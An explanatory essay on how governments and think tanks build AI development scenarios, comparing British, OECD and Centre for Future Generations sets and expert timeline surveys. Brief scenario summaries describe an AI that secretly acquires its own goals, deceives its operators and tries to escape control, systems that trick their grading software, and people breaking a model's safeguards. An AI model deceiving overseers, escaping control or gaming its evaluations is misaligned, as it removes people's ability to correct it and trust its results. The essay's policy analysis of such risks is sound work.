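# How to widen the range of AI development scenarios used in governance

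## What AI scenarios are for and what makes a set of them broad

An AI scenario is a coherent account of one way that artificial intelligence and its surroundings could develop by a stated date. Its writers do not claim that it will happen. Governments and international bodies, including the British government and the OECD, publish small sets of scenarios and use them to test policies. Officials suppose that each scenario in turn has come true and look for ways a proposed law or spending plan would fail. This test finds only the weaknesses that the scenarios expose, so its usefulness depends heavily on the breadth of the set. Breadth means how much of the plausible range the set covers, both for each uncertain factor and for the ways those factors combine.

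### Five terms and one example

People who write about the future of AI use several terms for related ideas, which are easier to compare using a single example. The example here is an AI system that can do most of the tasks that a person working remotely at a computer can do.

A forecast states what will happen or when, with a probability attached or implied, such as "There is a 40% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2030" (the figures are illustrative). A useful forecast needs a target that people can check afterwards. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a good one. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human players in 1997. Most other attempts to forecast AI did worse, perhaps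 because their targets, such as machine intelligence in general, had no agreed measure.

A timeline is someone's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, given as a single date or as probabilities over a range of dates. For example, someone might put 10% on the remote-worker system arriving by 2028, 40% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. The forecast above would then be one point on that timeline. A trajectory is the path of capability over time, including its speed and shape. Two people can share a timeline and still disagree about the trajectory. One might expect steady gains, with AI taking over invoices one year and customer complaints the next, while the other expects little change until 2029 and then everything within a few months. A labour ministry would have years of warning on the first trajectory and almost none on the second.

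A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose future state nobody knows. One example here is whether employers use the system to replace their staff or to help them. A scenario combines a trajectory with particular answers to the critical uncertainties and tells the result as a story. For instance, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has two scenarios in which AI can automate most remote work. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In the other, employers remove people from most tasks and a large share of office workers lose their jobs.

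Definitions of "scenario" agree more than the word's reputation for vagueness suggests. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning and counted the words in them. They found broad agreement that scenarios are plausible stories about the future, that they depend on forces outside their users' control, and that they come in sets whose members differ meaningfully. But of the 378 uses of common terms that they sorted, 70 concerned whether a scenario is possible, plausible and consistent, and only 23 concerned how scenarios differ from one another. Word counts are a crude measure of a field's priorities, but these suggest that the literature has more to offer on what makes a single scenario good than on how far apart the scenarios in a set should be.

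### Why several scenarios and not one forecast

Public bodies turn to scenario sets under deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, lists three things that people may not know or agree on: how the system works, what probabilities to assign to its uncertain parts, and how to value the results.

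The remote-worker system raises all of these. One economist models AI as an office technology like the spreadsheet, which takes decades to change how firms work. Another thinks that AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. Their estimates of the chance that the system arrives by 2030 will rest on different models of the world, and averaging them will give a figure that neither economist believes. Even if they agreed on a number, they might disagree about whether a country with far more output and far fewer office jobs has done well.

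A policy tuned to a single best guess does well if the guess is right. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are right often enough for people to rely on them but fail when conditions shift, which is when planners most need them. He gives an example in *Scenarios* (1985). In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

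Assigning probabilities is also politically difficult. Where many parties have a stake, Lempert and colleagues expect each to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. With scenarios, the parties need only accept that each story could happen. But a single scenario is not enough. Lempert and colleagues compare it to "a one-legged stool", and DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, complained about defence studies that gave the reader only one scenario to accept or reject.

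Scenarios without probabilities are harder to use in decisions that depend on how likely each future is. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split between scenarios and forecasts at central banks, where scenarios supply narratives with no probabilities and forecast distributions supply probabilities with little economic interpretation. If whoever writes the scenarios declines to estimate likelihoods, as the Government Office for Science did, a finance minister dividing a budget between two futures will probably weight them by instinct. Forecasts are the better tool where people share a model and have good data, as with chess ratings. That kind of agreement seems far off for AI in the 2030s, with jobs, security and relations between states all in question.

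### Where the practice came from

Most accounts trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND who wrote stories of hypothetical wars. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten labelled these stories "scenarios", a term Hollywood had already replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn adopted it. In 1967 Kahn led an exercise at the Hudson Institute on the world up to the year 2000, and Wack and his Shell colleague Ted Newland took part. Shell began trying scenarios in 1971 and from 1973 recommended them throughout the company in place of its old forecasting system. Legend has it that scenarios let Shell foresee the 1973 oil crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats much of this as myth-making and finds that the company also used scenarios to promote a future in which oil companies prospered. Harvard Business Review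 (2013) likewise holds that prediction was never the main purpose.

### Three ways a set can be narrow

A set of scenarios can look varied and still cover a narrow range of possibilities. Suppose a health ministry publishes three scenarios for 2035. In One Supplier, hospitals rent all their AI from a single American company. In Many Clinics, doctors run free models on their own machines. In Public Refusal, protests by patients keep AI out of diagnosis. The politics differ greatly, but in all three, an AI system that can do a remote worker's job arrives in 2032 or 2033, because the drafting group settled on that date early and never reconsidered it. The ministry therefore can't use the set to test how its plans would fare if the system arrived in 2028 or still hadn't arrived by 2035.

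Shell's planners made this mistake. According to Wack, in all four of their 1971 scenarios the oil-producing governments increased their tax take at a renegotiation due in 1975. The 1972 scenarios that included a supply disruption also placed it in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

A finance ministry might write three scenarios called Slow, Medium and Fast, in which a given AI system has not arrived by 2035, arrives in 2032, or arrives in 2028. These scenarios differ only in timing. In all three, three American companies own the leading systems, the systems do what their operators intend, and the major powers keep to common safety standards. Wack used the term "first-generation" for scenarios that merely put different numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and he thought they were no help to anyone with a decision to make.

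A set of scenarios is harder to recognize as narrow when the endings differ widely but the causal story is the same. Imagine that a prime minister's office commissions three scenarios called Boom, Mass Unemployment and Loss of Control. They differ in their dates and in who owns the technology, but in all three, more computing power makes AI more capable, employers adopt it as soon as it is capable enough, and the ending depends on whether the government reacted in time. The set has no scenario in which banks and hospitals decline to use a highly capable system because no insurer will cover its mistakes, or in which mediocre systems in very wide use cause serious harm. A distance measure, which scores how far apart two scenarios are, might still rate this set as broad, because it includes only the factors that somebody thought to list.

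The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption, although legal barriers, restricted access or the habits of organisations could keep adoption low. Scenario writers can also repeat the same storyline unintentionally. Lempert and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred stories driven by one dramatic event to stories in which small changes accumulate. A group of experts with that preference could write several AI futures that all depend on a sudden breakthrough or disaster, and not notice that they had left out gradual ones.

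Adding more scenarios does not by itself make a set broader. The UN's climate panel once used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Its report was a consensus document, and according to Lempert and colleagues, none of the scenarios described a deeply unpleasant future.

### What narrowness costs

Suppose the government uses the Slow, Medium and Fast scenarios to stress-test a licensing law, checking the law against each one. The law requires any company that trains a leading AI model to admit state inspectors before releasing it. The inspectors have time to spare in Slow and keep up in Medium, but they fall behind in Fast, so the drafters add a clause that lets the ministry triple their number at short notice. The law now passes the test in all three scenarios.

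The set includes no scenario in which a foreign developer publishes the weights of a leading model, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. In such a scenario, a criminal group could take a copy, strip out the safeguards and use it to attack hospital computers. The group would need no licence because it had trained nothing, and inspectors would have nobody to inspect, however many there were. The money spent on inspectors would do more good if it went to the hospitals' computer security. A similar future already appears in one of the British scenarios, where open models close much of the gap with closed ones and malicious use spreads widely.

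The government is arguably worse off than if it had run no test. Beforehand, a cautious official might have worried about what the law could not reach. Now a document shows the law succeeding every time on speed, the one thing the ministry was already worried about. Lempert and colleagues argue that any choice of a few scenarios to span a complex future is ultimately arbitrary and will miss futures that matter. They were arguing for a rival method, in which computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, but their objection holds even if one rejects that method. A broader set makes a miss like this one less likely but cannot rule it out.

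### What breadth costs

Readers can absorb only a few scenarios, and each one adds to the planners' work. At Shell's French company, Wack and his colleagues began with two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy. Combining two states of each gave four scenarios, and the planners saw that describing all four in the detail of a normal plan would almost quadruple their work. Shell's 1972 set had six scenarios, and Wack later wrote that "six are far too many." His second *Scenarios* article (1985) opens with a futurist presenting another set of six, which Wack called beautifully written and, when pressed, "impenetrable".

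Having many scenarios also makes it harder to set priorities. A government considering eight futures can find a reason for almost any programme in at least one of them, whether that programme is hiring inspectors, retraining workers or building a national computing centre. If it spreads a fixed budget across all of these programmes, each may get too little money to work. The scenarios alone cannot determine which programmes to drop because, as Lempert and colleagues point out, scenario planning has no systematic way of comparing policies.

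Wack learned to include one "surprise-free" scenario close to what managers already expected, even though such a future rarely comes to pass, because managers who saw only alien possibilities would reject the whole exercise. This suggests some restraint in including futures that readers find implausible, but Wack also used one deliberately. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios had ample oil for everyone, and the planners nicknamed it "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producer countries happy to drain their reserves, and no crisis that would call for spare capacity. They presented it to show managers how improbable business as usual had become. An implausible scenario can be useful if readers had been tacitly relying on it. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they learned from the scenarios.

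Most of these drawbacks grow with the number of scenarios and with their strangeness. Four scenarios that differ in speed, in who controls AI and in what drives events can cover more ground than ten that differ only in speed, and they take less effort to read. Well before anyone writes a scenario, the builders gather views from people who disagree, since a factor that nobody mentions will not appear in any scenario. They then set a range of speeds and dates for AI progress that is wide enough to include the early and late dates that informed people defend. They combine that range with the other critical uncertainties and remove the combinations that make no sense. Usually far too many remain, so they select a few that a minister can keep in mind. Officials then test policies against each scenario and watch for signs of which one the world is approaching.

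## How governments and international bodies have built and compared AI scenarios

The British government, the OECD and a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, have each published a set of AI scenarios and explained how they developed them. Readers can use these explanations to work out much of what each body left out, and often why.

### The first British set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Staff consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well states cooperate. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

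Taking one extreme from each of the five pairs gives 32 combinations. According to a later account by the Government Office for Science, the staff tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations they found implausible or incoherent, a technique known as morphological analysis, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the staff wrote a full narrative for each.

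In AI Disappoints, the technology improves more slowly than many expected and investors lose interest. In AI 'Wild West', many actors, including authoritarian states, have a wide range of moderately capable systems. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, businesses use narrow but capable systems from technology firms to automate jobs, and the public turns against them. The last two scenarios have much more capable AI. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, powerful open-source models behave erratically. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a system spreads through the economy although it may be too general for anyone to test properly.

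The office scored the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and none scored above 3 for global cooperation. Half of the original 32 combinations had the cooperative extreme, so highly cooperative futures were lost as the list was turned into finished scenarios. The office's own rules probably contributed. The staff left out British policy because departments were going to test policies against the scenarios, and a scenario in which a British licensing law had already worked would not help them decide whether Britain needed one. Most of the experts also thought that AI would go well only if governments intervened, so the staff left out every largely benign future.

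Leaving out British policy makes sense for a stress test, but leaving out good futures is harder to defend because policies can fail in those too. For example, a government might spend heavily on building its own AI systems because it expects foreign ones to be unsafe, and then the major powers might agree on standards that make the foreign ones safe to buy. The money would be wasted, and no scenario in the 2023 set would have helped the government anticipate this. The office conceded that it had worked quickly to meet the summit date and might have missed evidence or perspectives.

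### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published a new set of AI scenarios in June 2026. It worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and with the technology ministry. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed or advised on the work, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

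The office kept its five uncertainties, with some changes of name and content, and added a sixth. In 2023 it had treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. Peer reviewers' comments led it to separate the two, since firms can use AI everywhere and still keep their staff. In the new set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same score for AI capability and wide adoption by firms, but unemployment is stable in the first and at the level of a recession in the second. A finance ministry can compare the two to see how much of its budget depends on what employers do with the technology.

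Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations to check. The office reports no new count or vote. It rewrote its existing scenarios, and an annex pairs four of the five current scenarios with earlier ones. The 2023 vote therefore still shapes the set, although the experts voted when AI systems could do far less.

| Scenario (2026) | Closest scenario of 2023 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
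|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI 'Wild West' | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenarios. The annex lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, but the scenario lists it as 3, so calculations that use this score will differ depending on the source.

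The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, dangerous incidents push developers to make real progress on safety, the economy booms and most people keep their jobs. Its score of 5 for cooperation also fills the gap in cooperation scores. However, the scenario seems to conflict with the rule against including British policy. It has the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, agreeing on shared safety standards, and that would probably require a decision by the British government.

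To make room, the office merged the two 2023 scenarios with the most capable AI, which had scored 1 and 4 for safety. The merged scenario, Take-Off, scores 1. In it, the leading AI system has secretly acquired its own goals and deceives its operators while running critical systems. This is reasonable to plan for, but the set no longer includes a future in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and also does what its operators want. Such a future would raise hard questions about who those operators are and how everyone else would support themselves. With this set, a department can't examine those questions without also dealing with an AI that is trying to escape control.

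The five scenarios also diverge late, so an official making a decision about 2027 will find little difference between them. In the two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. AI becomes able to do most remote work in 2029 in Transformation Economy and by 2030 in Augmented Growth, and it overtakes the experts in 2029 in Take-Off.

### The OECD's four classes of progress

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It covers only how capable the best AI systems will be by the end of the decade, using evidence available up to October 2025. Its conclusions are not the official view of the OECD or its members.

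The scenarios fall into four classes. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed instructions and a person to check their work. In Progress Slows, they are useful assistants that can finish well-defined tasks a person would need hours or days to do. In Progress Continues, they complete many professional projects that would take a person a month, if the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all mental tasks and can revise their own goals when circumstances change.

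Each class comes with a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic research slowed after the 1960s, when the easy discoveries had run out. The parallels for the faster classes are computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing, where new techniques made costs fall faster and faster.

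Hobbs and colleagues also quantified the classes by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. On software tasks, this horizon had been doubling about every seven months. For Progress Stalls, they assumed one more doubling and then none, which gives a horizon of four hours in 2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer, and the horizon reaches two days. If the current pace continues, it reaches 24 days. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10% sooner, and the horizon exceeds a month.

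Because AI's capabilities are uneven, they scored each class on nine capability indicators that the OECD had developed earlier, rather than giving it a single number. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, and all nine stay the same in Progress Stalls.

| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
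| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The four classes assume that abilities which improve faster than others today will keep doing so. Eight variants, two for each class, drop that assumption. In Simple Robots, AI has the same language and reasoning abilities as in Progress Slows, but robots can also cope with clutter and changing light. In Digital-Only AI, systems are as intelligent as those in Progress Continues but almost useless outside a computer. In Forgetful AI, systems are creative and can monitor their own reasoning, but fail at tasks that require them to learn and retain something. The remaining variants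 are AI as a Narrow Tool, Simple AI Agents, Socially-Limited AI, Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence.

These variants are the paper's most useful idea for widening a set of scenarios. A ministry responsible for care homes would plan very differently for Simple Robots than for Digital-Only AI, yet both would sit near the middle of any scale from slow to fast. The British set has only one score for capability, so it can't represent the difference.

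The OECD scenarios cover little besides AI capability. They include investment, regulation and public opinion as possible causes of fast or slow progress, but do not describe what would happen to jobs, crime or relations between states. They are closer to trajectories than to full scenarios, and a government would have to add these outcomes before it could test a labour law against them.

### What the OECD's experts expected

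Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics from North and South America, Asia and Europe. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are known for their warnings about advanced AI, the robot builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, and Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute. None of them came from the companies that build the leading systems. A separate OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios afterwards.

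The interviewers asked the experts how well they expected AI to perform in 2030, how much human help it would still need, and what it would still fail at. The answers fitted the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. The experts expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and routine computer work, and slower gains in robotics, creativity and open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check.

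The experts were much less willing to rule scenarios out. All of them considered a wide range plausible, though the range differed between experts. Some thought that Progress Accelerates or even superintelligence was possible by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Some could imagine progress halting. A few positions spanned more than one class of scenario, since some experts expected slow progress for a few years and then, in later decades, AI as capable as in Progress Accelerates.

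The OECD made its set of scenarios much wider by asking experts what they could not exclude, rather than only what they expected. On software tasks, the published range starts at four hours and has no upper limit. If the OECD had used only what the experts expected, it would have published just the two middle classes, with a range from two days to 24 days.

The paper gives no tally, however, so "some experts" might be two of the nine or six of them, and a reader can't judge how much support the plateau had. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities and conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four classes. That is a weak test, since a scenario with a 1% chance would pass as easily as one with a 40% chance.

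### The think tank's 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 with its staff, senior fellows and an independent group of experts. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty, and kept the nine that seemed least dependent on one another.

This second filter removed factors that came too early or too late in a chain of causes. A global recession was too early, because its main effect would be to cut funding for AI. Job losses were too late, because they would depend largely on how autonomous AI systems became. The British office made the opposite choice about jobs a year later. Its two middle scenarios have the same AI capability but different unemployment, which is a fair argument against the think tank's choice.

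Each of the nine factors became a yes-or-no question, and most were unusually precise. AI research counts as automated if AI agents speed up the whole process at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. Thresholds like these let people agree afterwards on whether something has happened, which would be very hard with a score of 3 out of 5 for cooperation.

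Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team narrowed these down by rejecting pairs and triples of answers that could not or should not go together. Each rejection removed many combinations at once, so the team did not have to read through all 512. It then sorted the rest into about ten groups. The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research make capability grow very quickly. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI.

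The Centre for Future Generations gives different kinds of reasons for several of its rejections. One is almost purely logical. The team assumed that the front-runner would be an American company, but such a company can hardly be at least a year ahead of everyone else if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

The team also made a political judgement when it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in any world where AI has not automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation. Open Frontier, a scenario in the British set of 2026, is close to a counterexample. In it, progress has slowed and AI has not fully automated AI research, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, conflict in East Asia has disrupted the supply of chips,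 and state cyberattacks are driving escalation.

In a third rejection, the team dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and cause no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse matters more for policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because such futures were unlikely. The remaining scenarios will tend to make a ban on open models look better than it should, because they leave out the cases where a ban would destroy something valuable and prevent little harm. Most scenario builders probably make cuts like this. The think tank deserves credit for writing it down, because readers can now put the missing case back.

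The scenarios in *The future of AI* are also structured differently from the British ones, which describe the world in 2030 and sketch how it got there. The Plateau scenario, for example, is a story with dated events. Developers run short of good data, and their systems learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 an imaginary company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run.

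In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 people treat AI as an ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases the weights of a similar model. By December 2027 a research collective has broken through that model's safeguards, uncensored copies have spread online, and hackers are using them for a wave of cybercrime. Governments then ban the open publication of models above a certain size. Because governments act inside the story, readers can see a policy come too late. This is difficult to show under the British rule against including British policy in scenarios. But the two very different endings depend on the result of a single experiment, which fits the preference for dramatic events that Lempert and colleagues describe.

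### How wide the sets are

| | Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 2030 | Plateau runs to 2029 |
| Lowest capability | Somewhat better than in the early 2020s | Substantially better than in 2026 | About the level of 2025 | Useful but narrow systems after progress flattens |
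| Highest capability | A system perhaps too general for anyone to evaluate fully | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Beyond the most capable people at most or all tasks | An intelligence explosion |
| Experts | More than 70 consulted | 16 named outside experts, plus workshops with 13 government bodies | Nine interviewed, plus review by an expert group | Own staff and fellows, plus an independent group |
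| Probability | Not predictions | None estimated | None assigned | Not predictions |
| Policy | No British policy | No British policy | A possible cause of faster or slower progress | Governments act within the stories |

The British and OECD sets differ most at the bottom of the range. Even a capability score of 1 in the British update means AI that writes nearly all code and completes tasks that would take an experienced person days in fields such as cybersecurity. The Government Office for Science sorts its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. These three trajectories correspond to the OECD's upper three classes, and the British set has no equivalent of the OECD's Progress Stalls.

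The office had some reason to raise the floor. It cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help. These put the time horizon for software tasks, measured at 50% reliability, at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The OECD's plateau has a horizon of four hours in 2030, which AI had already passed when the OECD published the scenario in February 2026. METR's figures cover only software tasks and reveal little about memory, social skills or robots, which are also part of the OECD's description. Even so, a stall at the 2025 level is no longer plausible for programming. The think tank's Plateau is similarly dated, because it assumes that progress flattens out during 2026.

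AI progress could still stop later. In Plateau's first ending, even the enormous training run of 2027 brings only modest gains, and Hobbs and colleagues mention in one sentence that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The British set has no such scenario. Such a stop would matter a great deal to a department that has already counted the savings from AI agents it expects to use in 2029, or to a government that has promised data centres electricity for increasingly large training runs.

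The first key finding of the British update is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The scenarios could not have contradicted this, because the Government Office for Science had defined the lowest point on the scale as an improvement on the present. A reader could easily miss this gap. The finding may well be right, and the office also drew its findings from research and consultation.

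### How independent the sets are

The British and OECD scenario sets agree closely about what AI could do in 2030. The two teams did not work separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence for these descriptions than independent agreement would be.

The OECD paper and the Government Office for Science's update shared some contributors. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper as a member of the OECD's foresight unit. He was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience by the time of the update, and the Government Office for Science lists him among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on it. The AI Security Institute helped produce the update and had a member on the project team, and one of its staff was among the nine people the OECD interviewed. The British delegation to the OECD also commented on the OECD paper.

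The texts overlap as well. In the fastest scenario of each set, AI-controlled robots cope with "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles", a phrase that is part of a 15-word passage identical in both documents. The slower scenarios also share wording. When progress slows, AI in both sets has "a basic understanding of people" and can deal with people or services on a user's behalf. When progress continues, it works within human-set limits "towards a given objective", on tasks that would take a person about a month.

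Two teams would be very unlikely to arrive at this wording independently. The OECD paper came out four months earlier, so the British drafters probably worked from it, unless both teams used an earlier text. Either way, the two descriptions of AI capability should count as roughly one judgement. A third government that took reassurance from their agreement would be counting some of the same people's views twice.

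The overlap is weaker evidence about the rest of the British set. The OECD scenarios do not score access, security, adoption, jobs or cooperation, so the office can't have taken its scores for those from them. The two ranges also differ, even though some of the same people worked on both, since only one set includes the plateau. Borrowing a careful description is sensible for a small team because it saves work and lets officials in different countries talk about the same future.

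The British version, however, leaves out a qualification from the OECD sentence it borrows about robots. The OECD paper adds that robots still largely lag behind humans in roles such as warehouse and building work unless developed for that particular role. A labour ministry reading the OECD paper would expect these workers to keep an advantage over general-purpose robots even in the fastest scenario, but one reading only the British version might conclude that they had lost it.

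The Centre for Future Generations worked more independently. It finished writing its scenarios in April 2025, ten months before the OECD paper appeared. But it exchanged informal feedback with the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read story of very fast AI progress, and met regularly with other scenario writers in a network founded by the research group Convergence Analysis. It also took the first British set of scenarios as confirmation that it had chosen the right method.

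All three bodies also used much of the same evidence. Each relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power, data and money that go into AI. Each also drew on the International AI Safety Report or its writers, and Bengio, who chairs that report, was one of the OECD's nine. Careful people who study the same data will often agree for good reasons, but if Epoch AI has overestimated how long developers can keep adding computing power, all three sets of scenarios are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A body that wants its scenarios to serve as a second opinion would do better to write its own account of what AI could do by 2030 before reading the existing ones.

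## Whether AI experts converge on a narrow set of futures

Surveys taken between 2016 and 2026 show that AI experts do not expect the same few futures. If they did, the overlap between the British and OECD teams would matter less, because any careful team would write much the same set of scenarios. The published figures are easy to misread, though, because a wide range of dates can come from experts who contradict one another or from experts who agree that nobody can be sure.

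### Disagreement, doubt and camps

Suppose a labour ministry asks four experts when AI will be able to do most remote work. Each gives a best guess and a standard deviation, which indicates how far from the guess the date could easily fall. (If an expert's doubt follows a bell curve, the true date should lie within one standard deviation of the guess about two times in three.) The ministry pools the answers, giving each expert equal weight. The variance of the pooled dates, which is the square of their standard deviation, splits exactly into two parts:

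total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their best guesses

The average of the experts' own variances measures the doubt within each expert, and the variance of their best guesses measures the disagreement between them. Here are three imaginary panels:

| Panel | Best guesses | Each expert's standard deviation | Doubt within experts | Disagreement between experts | Total variance |
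|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Doubt | 2050, 2050, 2050, 2050 | 17 years | 289 | 0 | 289 |
| Two Camps | 2035, 2035, 2065, 2065 | 8 years | 64 | 225 | 289 |
| Scattered | 2029, 2047, 2053, 2071 | 8 years | 64 | 225 | 289 |

The pooled standard deviation is 17 years in every panel, so a minister who saw only that figure could not tell the panels apart, but they call for different sets of scenarios. In Shared Doubt, a fifth expert like the other four would add nothing, and the ministry would do better to ask each of the four for the earliest and latest dates they would defend. In Two Camps, the ministry needs a scenario for each camp, because one in which the system arrives in the average year, 2050, would be 15 years away from everyone's best guess. Scattered has no camps to represent, and a ministry that interviewed only two of its four experts would usually miss the earliest view or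 the latest. Two Camps and Scattered have identical variances, so the ministry has to look at the individual answers to tell which one it has.

An expert who thinks the system may never arrive has no average arrival date, so this calculation doesn't work for many real answers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the system will exist by 2035, avoids the problem. If the experts' average probability is p, the total variance is p(1 − p). The variance of their individual probabilities comes from disagreement, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

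### Two wordings, decades apart

The research group AI Impacts has run four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, for which the group contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, gives the main results.

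Every round included one question about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another about when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the year by which the researchers, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance of each.

| Round | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
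| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey's dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are far apart. They should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. If anything, the occupations should come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

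The order of the questions may be one reason. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that 774 participants answered the question about occupations. Before answering it, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate may well choose a later date.

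In April 2026 the research institute RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. The review makes the gap between the two dates look more reasonable than it is, because one passage says the earlier date is for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from a different survey, whereas AI Impacts asked about every task.

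A team that builds scenarios around one of these dates may therefore be choosing between question wordings more than between expert opinions. In the latest survey round, answers to the first question suggest that machines could outdo people at all work within the careers of today's junior officials, while answers to the second suggest that this will happen after most of those officials have died.

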